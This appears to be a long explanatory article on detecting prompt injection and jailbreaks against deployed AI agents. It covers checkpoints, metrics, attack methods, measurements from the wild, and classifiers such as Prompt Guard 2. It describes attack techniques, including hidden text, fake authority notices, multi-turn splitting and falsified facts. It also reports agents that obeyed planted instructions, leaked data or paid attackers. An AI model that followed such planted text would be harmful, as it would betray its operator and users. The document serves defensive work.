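# Detecting manipulation attempts against deployed AI agents

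## What does it mean to detect manipulation of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools, for example to search a mailbox, run a command, fetch a web page or issue a payment. The organisation that deploys the agent, called its operator, sets a policy on what the agent may say and do. Some people try to make the agent break that policy by typing a manipulative request or planting text where the agent will read it. Detecting manipulation means using software to score the agent's inputs and outputs and flag any that look like such an attempt.

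Detection is needed because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. An agent's model receives the operator's rules, a customer's question and a stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing in that arrangement guarantees that it will follow only the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces many weaknesses of these systems to this shared channel and compares the problem with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a visitor types a command into a form and the database runs it.

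### One task, step by step

NIST describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and puts the result into the next prompt. Suppose an online shop runs such an agent for customer service, with access to the support mailbox, outgoing email and refunds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the problem using a similar worker, human or AI, who can give refunds for an employer and hears all day from outsiders with a reason to mislead.

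The operator first writes a system prompt, the instructions that the software places before all other text. This one allows refunds only for damaged or missing goods, requires a staff member's approval for refunds above $100, and forbids giving one customer's details to another. A customer then types a user message saying that the lamp from her latest order arrived broken and that she has emailed a photo and the courier's report. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for her address, and ordinary software runs the search. The tool output, two emails, is added to the model's input for its next step. The model then outputs a second tool call, for a $40 refund. The payment system returns a confirmation, and the model writes its final response, telling the customer that the money is on its way.

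That makes one user message, two tool calls, two tool outputs and one response. A longer task repeats the cycle of tool call and output many times.

### Where a detector can sit

Microsoft's platform for building agents, Foundry, lets operators attach checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. OpenAI offers developers similar guardrails on inputs, outputs and tools, and lets them pause a run until a person approves a sensitive step. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight interception points, including the agent's startup and shutdown and the moments just before and after each call to the model. A detector can judge only the text it receives, and each of the four basic points supplies a different part of the interaction.

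A check on the user prompt runs before the model has done anything, so stopping an abusive request there takes the least compute. The check can read the customer's message but not the mailbox. It cannot establish whether the lamp broke, and it will miss manipulation hidden in the attached report if the message itself is innocent.

A check on the tool output scans the two emails before they reach the model. Strangers' text enters an agent through tool output, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a detector at this point in the company's coding agent. It scans files, web pages and command results, and adds a warning for the model when the content looks like an attempt at hijacking. But text can mislead without containing any instruction. For example, a forged report from a courier looks much like a real one. OpenAI argues that for well-developed attacks, telling malicious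 inputs from ordinary ones becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to do so. The check also can't establish what the model will do with the text, since a model may well ignore a hostile email.

When the agent makes a tool call, the detector can see the proposed action, such as a refund with its amount and order number. This is the operator's last chance to prevent an effect outside the conversation. The call alone is rarely enough to tell whether the action is legitimate, so the designer has to decide how much of the conversation the detector also sees. Extra context can mislead the detector. For this reason, Anthropic gives its action detector the user's messages and the tool calls, but withholds the tool outputs, which may contain the text that misdirected the agent, and the agent's own explanations, which may be persuasive enough to misdirect the detector too.

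Checking an agent's final response can catch a leak to the person in the conversation, such as a reply containing another customer's address. But it comes too late to stop anything the agent has already done. For example, an agent could email the whole customer list to a stranger and then write a polite, harmless reply.

Operators can leave an agent's tool use unchecked without noticing. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks user input and the final output for violent content but has no such control for tools, so it scans neither the tool calls nor the tool responses for violence. The agent's guardrail also entirely replaces the underlying model's, so a stricter setting on the model would not cover them either.

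### Jailbreaks, injections and plain requests

A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to try to make a model break its rules, typically by getting around its trained refusals. Prompt injection is text meant to replace the instructions an agent should follow. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone has planted it in content the agent reads, such as an email, web page or document. A plainly forbidden request uses no trick, as when a customer asks for another buyer's home address. Such requests deserve their own category because models have granted them. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes tests in which leading models of the time complied with malicious agent tasks without any jailbreak. Mistral Large 2, an older model, reached a harm score of 82.2%.

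Security writers disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates them by the attacker's aim. A jailbreaker, usually the user, wants prohibited content, while an injector exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as stages of one attack, in which injection puts the attacker's instructions into the model's context and a jailbreak then loosens the model's restrictions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, which excludes direct injection. The programmer Simon Willison objected that NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection; the 2025 edition lists jailbreaks and direct injections side by side under the broader heading of direct prompting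 attacks.

One message to the shop's agent can fit several of these labels. Suppose a customer demands a $900 refund for an order that arrived intact, which the policy forbids. She adds a paragraph posing as a notice from the shop's management that lifts the refund limit, which is a direct prompt injection. She also frames the message as fiction to get the model to drop its refusals, which is a jailbreak. If she moves the notice into an email that the agent will fetch, the injection becomes indirect, and the email can also contain the jailbreak.

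The definitions classify that email differently because she wrote it herself. NIST's glossary classifies text by the route it takes to the agent, so the email counts as indirect injection. OpenAI's definition depends on who wrote the text, and since she is the user, the email would not be prompt injection at all. The route is more useful for anyone placing detectors, because it determines which checkpoint the text reaches first. The labels also matter because a detector trained to recognise attempts to override instructions won't catch a bare demand for $900, whereas a simple comparison with the refund policy will stop it.

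### Attacks and the agent's own mistakes

An agent can also break the policy when nobody has manipulated it. Anthropic gives four reasons why its coding agent might take a dangerous action: the agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, it may misjudge what an action will affect, it may be hijacked by planted instructions, or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see the last of these in practice. In one innocent error from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

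A mistake and an attack can also look the same at the shop. A customer asks for a refund on her last order, and the agent selects the order of another customer with the same surname. An attacker who wanted money paid out on that stranger's order would have to cause the same tool call. A detector that receives the call and the customer's message can flag the mismatched order in both cases, but it cannot tell whether the cause was a mistake or an attack. The difference does not matter for stopping the payment. Anthropic makes this point about stolen credentials, noting that sending them to an outside address conflicts with the user's request, whatever prompted the agent to do it. The company also notes that when tool outputs are withheld, the detector cannot tell whether the agent found an identifier through a search or made it up.

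The cause matters afterwards because an attacker may come back and other customers may be at risk, while a mistake calls for a clearer system prompt or a better search tool. To find out which it was, someone has to check the emails that the agent read. The cause also affects how to interpret published results. Anthropic tuned its action detector on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, so its score on those cases doesn't measure how well it detects deliberate attackers, even though the same block would apply to them. A detector at the action stage also misses attacks that the model ignored, so an operator who wants to know who is attempting attacks needs to check the inputs too.

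### Detection, training and permissions

Developers also train models to resist manipulation, and operators limit what agents can do. Both measures reduce harm without detecting anything, so it is easy to credit a detector with preventing the harm they prevented.

Developers train models to give the system prompt precedence over the user's text and over retrieved content. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such instruction hierarchies reduce the risk of injection without removing it, and that researchers have evaluated them mainly on models outside deployed agents. Training also stops many attacks. Most of those that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to get it to send secret information to a third party, and in most cases known to the company, they fail because the model refuses. Such a refusal does not necessarily raise an alert.

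A permission such as the $100 limit holds regardless of what the model has read if the payment software enforces it. If the limit exists only as text in the system prompt, other text may override it. OpenAI cites refund caps as an example of an enforced limit that contains the damage when an attempt to mislead the agent succeeds. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a June 2026 issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone. It draws attention to agents that combine private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, as the shop's agent does. The operator could let the agent send email only to the address on the customer's account, but then it could no longer write to the courier.

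A limit on an agent's actions does not prevent manipulation that stays within the limit. Someone can obtain twenty undeserved refunds of $90 without any one of them exceeding the cap, and only a component that examines the requests themselves could detect this. Such a component will miss some manipulation and flag some legitimate requests, so describing its errors takes several numbers.

### Measuring a detector

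Take a detector that checks 1,100 messages, of which 100 are attacks and 1,000 are harmless.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Suppose a detector screens 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless messages, and flags 90 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless messages. Its detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags, or 90%. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the remaining 10%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags, or 1%. Its precision is the share of flagged messages that are real attacks, 90 of the 100 flagged, or 90%. Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 1,000 of the 1,100 messages, or 91%.

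The detection rate and the false positive rate each depend on a single row of the table, so they do not change as attacks become rarer. Precision depends on a column that combines both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer.

Error rates also depend on what the table counts. Anthropic measures the fraction of dangerous actions that its detector lets through and the fraction of benign actions that it blocks. Other evaluations count prompts, documents or whole conversations. For example, if a detector examined each of the six items in the lamp conversation with a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 6% of such harmless conversations.

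Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. The 90% and 1% in the example therefore describe the detector at one threshold, and an operator could choose another.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is 1 if every attack scores higher than every harmless message and about 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, because the AUC also includes thresholds that no operator would tolerate.

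## What kinds of manipulation are attempted, and how often?

Every attempt to manipulate an agent has a route for getting text to the agent, a method of making the model comply, and a goal. A detector has to recognise the method, while the harm a missed attempt can do depends on the goal. Researchers can count only the attempts they can see, which are mostly on public web pages. Outsiders cannot count those that arrive in a company's mailboxes.

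### Routes into the agent

When a user tries to manipulate an agent through the conversation, the operator can connect the attempt to the user's account and history. For example, if a customer asks a shop's agent for the same undeserved refund in ten different ways, the log will contain all ten requests.

Indirect routes give the operator much less information to work with. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for testing agents, lists documents, tool outputs, web pages, memory and messages from other agents as places where injected text can appear. An attacker has to plant text on a web page only once, and as *AgentCanary* (2026) points out, it can then affect many agents repeatedly with no further effort. Email lets the attacker choose the target, since anyone who knows the shop's support address can send text to its agent. Documents often arrive through someone the operator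 trusts, such as a colleague who uploads a supplier's contract without noticing the text hidden in it. They can also affect software that never goes online. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test in which instructions in a local document led Cotypist, a typing assistant, to suggest inaccurate text and display the user's credentials.

An agent learns what a tool does from a description written by the tool's maker, and a malicious maker can include instructions for the agent there. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software, or load "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular tasks. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills and saw the number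 of malicious ones rise from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of these may install malware without manipulating the model, so the figures don't measure how many skills contain injections.

Some agents save notes between sessions. If planted text gets into those notes, the agent rereads it at the start of each session, even after the original page or email is gone. In an SC Media article, the security company Sophos advises operators to treat every write to memory as a security event and log it. Agents that share a task can also pass planted text to one another. An agent that has read a hostile page may repeat part of it in a report, and a detector that receives only the report cannot trace the words to their source.

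A check on tool outputs may miss tool descriptions and saved notes, because the software often puts them in the prompt before the agent's first tool call.

### Methods and the traces they leave

| Method | How it works | Trace for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as an authority | The text claims to come from someone the agent should obey or believe, such as the operator or a software maintainer. | The claimed author does not fit the channel, as when a notice from management arrives in a customer's email. |
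| Role-play and invented settings | The user asks the model to answer as a character, or inside a story where its rules supposedly do not apply. | A fictional frame surrounds a request that the policy would forbid on its own. |
| Hiding or encoding text | The attacker makes the text invisible to people, or writes it in a form that a model can read and a simple filter cannot. | The page's code conceals words from readers, or the text contains strings unlike ordinary language. |
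| Splitting a request | The attacker spreads the request over several messages or places so that each part looks harmless. | The aim shows only when a detector reads the parts together. |
| Ordinary-sounding social engineering | The attacker gives the agent a plausible reason to act, as a fraudster would give a clerk. | The text itself may contain nothing unusual, so the clearest sign is an action that the user's request does not explain. |

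The crudest method is to tell the model openly to drop its task and do something else. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected 15,387 injections from public web servers and found this direct override in 99% of them and jailbreak-style language in 43%. But they identified the injections by searching for known phrases, most of which are overrides, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how common subtler methods are.

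In this dataset, 87% of the injections were invisible to a person reading the page. Most were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code. Others used tiny type, text in the background colour or text positioned outside the visible area. This concealment helps a detector that receives the page's code, because honest authors rarely need white text on a white background. That evidence is lost if the software converts the page to plain text first.

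Some attacks fake authority more subtly than a false notice does. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a campaign, found by the security company Zscaler, in which an attacker disguised a site as an authoritative source. Models accepted it only when they had no trusted reference to compare it with. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes research in which the attacker falsifies a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or whether a check has already run, without giving any commands. The agent keeps working on the user's task with false information, so a detector that looks for commands has little to find.

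Role-play and splitting work best when the attacker can keep talking. Cisco researchers sent 15 models from five vendors 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 longer conversations with them, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. In the conversations they reframed refused requests, adopted personas, escalated gradually and broke tasks into parts. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way to 3.6% of the single prompts and 16.2% of the multi-turn attacks, and GPT-5.4 to 2.7% and 24.7%. Three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than the single prompts. Nova Micro, for example, gave way to 64.9% of single prompts but 30.9% of the longer attacks. Cisco tested the models without an operator's safeguards, so these figures measure the strength of the methods, not how often they would beat a deployed agent. *Divide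 and Inject* (2026) found that splitting also works when the fragments of an injection are placed in different locations and the agent puts them back together.

### What the attackers want

In data theft, the attacker wants the agent to send out information it can read, such as the shop's customer list. Unauthorised actions include payments, purchases and deletions that the user never requested. Some attackers, usually the users themselves, want the model to produce forbidden content. Others try to extract the agent's system prompt, which at the shop would tell a fraudster how large a refund to request without needing staff approval. Some people also try to bias an assistant's recommendations so that it praises their product or cites their page.

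Theft and unauthorised actions normally require a tool call, which a detector can compare with the user's request. Forbidden content and leaked instructions appear in the response. A biased recommendation is harder to spot because it looks like any other recommendation, and it is also easier for attackers to achieve. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents with up to 64 attack attempts per task. Against GPT-5.5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded in 81.43% of cases, compared with 28.52% for attacks that had to change something in the application. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 40.57% and 7.90%.

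### Injections on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering 2 to 3 billion web pages. Its researchers searched the archive for popular injection phrases, but most matches were harmless text from research papers, teaching material and security blogs about prompt injection. To filter these out, they had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each match and judge whether the text fit the page's subject or was suspiciously out of place. People then reviewed the results.

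Most of the injections that Google found fell into six categories. Some were pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Others offered guidance, such as context to include in a summary. Businesses tried to get assistants to promote them over their rivals. Some site owners tried to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google labelled the other two categories malicious: data theft, and destruction, such as deleting the files on a user's machine. It found only a few theft attempts, which were crude and did not use the techniques researchers had published in 2025. It thought the destructive example was unlikely to succeed.

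Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the rise could represent a handful of pages or thousands. A few people could also have caused it. Khodayari and colleagues found one template on 1,463 pages that belonged to two sites. The archive leaves out most social media, pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. Google's figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest in crude injections on open websites, but it does not cover email.

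Khodayari and colleagues provide the missing counts for an earlier snapshot, from October 2025. They searched about half of it, 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as injections, on 9,676 pages at 285 sites, or about one page in 124,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,240 false alarms for every page that contained one of these injections. The true rate of injections is higher, since the search misses disguised ones and those in languages other than English. The pages an agent reads will also differ from a cross-section of the web.

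They added more injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, and sorted the whole collection by apparent objective. An injection can have more than one objective.

| Apparent objective | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system or corrupting its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
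| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing secrets or hidden instructions | 13 | 10 |

Many people who write these injections are trying to protect their own sites. A typical example is a profile page that tells AI systems not to reuse the biography on it. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, and 1.8% came from user comments. A detector trained on override phrases would flag both a site owner's protest and a thief's instruction, so the agent's operator has to decide whether it wants alerts for both.

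Data theft makes up less than 0.1% of this collection, yet it is the aim of most attacks that OpenAI sees against ChatGPT. The crawl picks up anything addressed to AI systems, much of it aimed at scrapers, while OpenAI counts attacks on a product that holds users' private data. An operator whose agent can read private records should expect a mix of attacks closer to OpenAI's.

Researchers at the security company Forcepoint searched for live injections instead of scanning an archive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes payloads they found, including one with full details for a $5,000 payment, one meant to delete files and one meant to obtain a secret key. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns,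 though Forcepoint took templates shared across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Copying could explain the shared templates equally well. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections, and the most common one is only a request for random numbers.

### Criminal tooling

Criminals are discussing AI agents more often. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February through August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026), mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%. Jailbreaking remained the biggest topic, and discussion of it grew by roughly three quarters. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools to use against agents.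 Forum posts measure interest and are an unreliable guide to the number of attacks. For example, mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, probably partly because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

Some of the tooling bypasses the operator's agent. One seller offers a hacking agent that runs on stolen keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the key's owner pays for the attacks. Forum members are also moving to open-weights models that they can download and run on rented servers. No provider checks requests there, so attempts to obtain forbidden content never reach a detector, and the number of jailbreaks a provider sees could fall even while criminals attempt more of them.

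The attacks most directly relevant to operators target tool registries, the public lists from which developers pick tools for their agents. In a campaign called FakeGit, an attacker set up roughly 7,600 fraudulent repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to spread malware. More than 800 of them posed as AI skills or MCP servers to get listed in these registries.

### How often injections succeed

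Injections copied from real websites rarely work on current models. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, presenting each page in four formats. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the planted instruction 81 times, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for HTML, which still contains the code used to hide the instruction. Small models given plain text complied 8% of the time. In six runs the model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's output doesn't prove that it resisted. The test covered only summaries, and the models had no tools to misuse.

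Attackers who revise their text after each failure succeed far more often than those who use fixed text. *BrowseSafe++* started with fixed injections, which succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks across seven agents. After up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for the most resistant agent, Claude Sonnet 5, and to 95.41% for the weakest. The attack eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 284 of the tasks. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also adapts the attack to its target, and isolates individual variables across 14 models.

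People attacking by hand had a success rate that looks much lower. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a competition, designed with the British and US governments' AI institutes and several AI developers, in which participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with at least one success against every model. This rate is per attempt, whereas *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost if any of up to 64 attempts succeeds. If every attempt had an independent 3% chance, 64 attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why a success rate means little without the number of attempts, which *AutoPI* recommends reporting.

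### Demonstrations, attempts and confirmed harm

The best-known case, EchoLeak, is a demonstration by researchers at Aim Labs. They found that one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's mail and files, leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* reports that the attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's own injection classifier. Aim Labs warned Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, a month before the researchers went public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Willison's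 *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) calls it an extended variant of a data theft attack already seen in a dozen products.

Other demonstrations also used commercial products. When Brave's researchers asked Mozilla Tabstack, a browsing service, to summarise a page, hidden instructions made it send the conversation history to a form the attacker controlled. The Hacker News describes attacks in which falsified facts made browsing agents press a purchase button and made coding assistants propose a stranger's command, which would run once the developer approved it. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but none involved a real victim.

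Google and Forcepoint found attempts in the wild, in text that strangers had put online for any agent to read. Zscaler also found the case that comes closest to a traceable crime. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site that offered a Python software library and hid instructions telling agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. When Zscaler tested it on 26 models in a sandbox, four paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the fee, so there is no confirmed victim.

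The Sophos article calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the prominent examples come from researchers, and adds that no widely understood disaster has yet struck a large company. Public evidence of confirmed harm from manipulated agents is therefore limited, perhaps partly because victims don't notice. Zscaler's director of security research suspects that the attacker chose payments of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Data theft is even harder to notice because the owner still has the data, and a company that discovers a leak may never trace it to a hostile email its agent read.

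## How does a detector classify the text an agent is given?

A text detector scores a message, email or web page before the agent's model acts on it. Operators have five main ways to produce the score. They can search the text for known phrases, compare it with stored attacks, train a small model to label it, have a general language model apply a written policy to it, or alter it slightly and check whether the agent's model then refuses it. Activation probes instead read the internal states of the agent's model.

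### Rules and pattern lists

The detector that takes the least compute is a list of patterns. Developers usually write these as regular expressions, each of which describes a set of strings. One expression can match "refund limit", "refund limits" and the same words with extra spaces between them. Software flags any incoming text that matches a pattern. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of open-source detectors that Meta uses to protect its agents. Any developer who can write a regular expression can add a scanner to the set, so an operator who learns of a new attack can block its exact wording within minutes.

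Patterns can also help decode disguised text before another detector reads it. In *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a pattern finds encoded passages, and the software decodes them and marks them as decoded. Without this step, the next component would classify the encoded text as harmless. The whole stage adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to a request. Other patterns match stock openings, such as a claim to be doing research. Honest users write these too, so a match only makes the system more sensitive and never blocks a prompt by itself.

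A rule misses any attack that its author did not foresee. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that caught 1 of the 60 attacks in a public dataset. It caught 14 after a database of known attack sequences was added, and it flagged no more of the dataset's 56 harmless samples than before. But the same addition raised the false positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on NotInject, a collection of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. The online shop's operator would face the same trade-off, because a pattern for "refund limit" would flag both the email with the false notice from management and every customer who asks what the limit is.

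### Similarity to stored attacks

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare a new text with known attacks by meaning instead of wording. It treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows with the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. With two numbers per text, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings are longer, and the model in Reflex-Guard produces 384 numbers per text.

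The operator stores the embeddings of known attacks. When a new text arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the nearest stored attacks and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Adding a new attack to the store requires no training.

Ahmed and colleagues instead train a simple classifier on the embeddings. In one of the seven versions they tried, the classifier multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The system caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took 37.6 milliseconds per prompt. Its default threshold is a probability of 0.25, but the researchers had to lower it to 0.03 to detect one family of attacks well. They tested only prompts from users, so the results do not show how the system handles an injection in a web page.

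### Small classifiers and Prompt Guard 2

Developers make a small classifier by fine-tuning a model that has already learned the general patterns of language, which means continuing its training on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a widely available example. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its smaller version has 22 million. Meta built both on DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft models that process text but don't generate it.

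According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the harmless training texts came from open datasets of web pages, user prompts and instructions for language models. The attacks came from collections of injections and jailbreaks, synthetic examples generated by Meta, and Meta's own attempts to defeat earlier versions.

The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text containing instructions that a model might follow by accident. Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that a detector without information about the user's intentions or the application's purpose raised too many false alarms on such text. Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious, and Meta reserves "malicious" for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to succeed. In the shop's case, the false notice should count as malicious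 and the bare demand for $900 as benign.

#### From text to decision

Suppose a customer writes "My lamp arrived broken." The software splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an ID number. The network turns these numbers into embeddings and passes them through several layers, which update each token's representation using information from the other tokens. The last layer produces a score for each of the two labels.

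The scores in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Say that the lamp message gets 3.1 for benign and −2.4 for malicious. A function called softmax turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(malicious) = e^(−2.4) / (e^(3.1) + e^(−2.4)) = 0.09 / 22.29 = 0.004

The email with the false notice gets −0.8 for benign and 2.2 for malicious:

P(malicious) = e^(2.2) / (e^(−0.8) + e^(2.2)) = 9.03 / 9.47 = 0.95

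At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the email but not the lamp message, and at 0.99 it flags neither. Meta's usage page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, lists a malicious score of 0.001 for a greeting and 1.000 for an open attempt to override instructions.

The 0.95 is not the chance that this email is an attack, because that chance also depends on how common attacks are in the shop's mail, and the model learned from a mixture of attacks and harmless texts that Meta chose. The score is still useful for ranking texts, but the operator has to find a suitable threshold by testing it on the shop's own messages. Meta's sample code picks the label with the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Meta measured its published detection rate at the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so an operator who copies the code should not expect the same rate.

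#### What Prompt Guard 2 detects

| Model | Detection rate at 1% false positives | ROC AUC, English | ROC AUC, other languages | Time per 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 97.5% | 0.998 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

These figures come from the model card, and Meta measured the times on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The LlamaFirewall paper reports an English AUC of 0.98 for the larger model, but its other figures match the model card's. Prompt Guard 1 ranked attacks above harmless texts almost as well overall as its successor, yet it missed nearly four fifths of attacks when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts. A small share of harmless texts must have scored as high as most attacks, so only a very high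 threshold could keep false alarms down.

Meta credits the improvement to a change in the training objective. Softmax depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3.1 and −2.4 give the same probability as 9.1 and 3.6. A separate quantity called energy also reflects the size of the scores, and is roughly −3.1 for the first pair and −9.1 for the second. Meta penalised strongly negative energies on harmless training texts, which discourages the network from memorising those texts and becoming extremely confident about them. Meta reports that text resembling known attacks then gets the highest scores even in unfamiliar data.

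Meta's test set is private, although the company built it from datasets it had not used in training. Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran the detector over recordings of ten models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks with injections planted in tool outputs. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 17.6% without a detector to 7.5%, and the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 47.0%. The recordings contained only one style of attack, which presents the planted text as important instructions. They warn that Prompt Guard may not be enough against more varied attacks.

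A small classifier can also misclassify harmless text that is unlike its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) excluded two other public classifiers from its comparison because they flagged every harmless passage tested from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Operators can reduce such errors by training the classifier further on their own examples, as Meta recommends, but this requires enough labelled text from their application.

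### Long documents

Prompt Guard 2 can read at most 512 tokens at once, which is somewhat under 400 English words. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. The highest segment score usually becomes the score of the whole document, because one hostile paragraph is enough to make a document dangerous. The detector in *BrowseSafe++* does this with overlapping windows of 512 tokens. An injection near the end of one window also appears in the next, so the score does not depend on where on the page the attacker put the text.

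Each extra window is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless window with probability p, and a document has N windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^N

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a detector with very short windows divides a 2,000-word document into 402 of them. With a 1% false positive rate per window, it would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length. With 512-token windows, the same document would need only about six, and the chance of a false flag would be 6%, as for the six items of the lamp conversation. Overlapping windows share text and tend to be wrong together, so the true rate is usually lower, but it still rises with document length.

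The formula also works in reverse. To keep the false positive rate for whole documents at α, each window may have a rate of only

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

To wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless documents with 402 windows each, a detector can flag only about 0.0025% of harmless windows, or one in 40,000. An operator would need to test it on several times 40,000 harmless windows to measure whether it meets that target.

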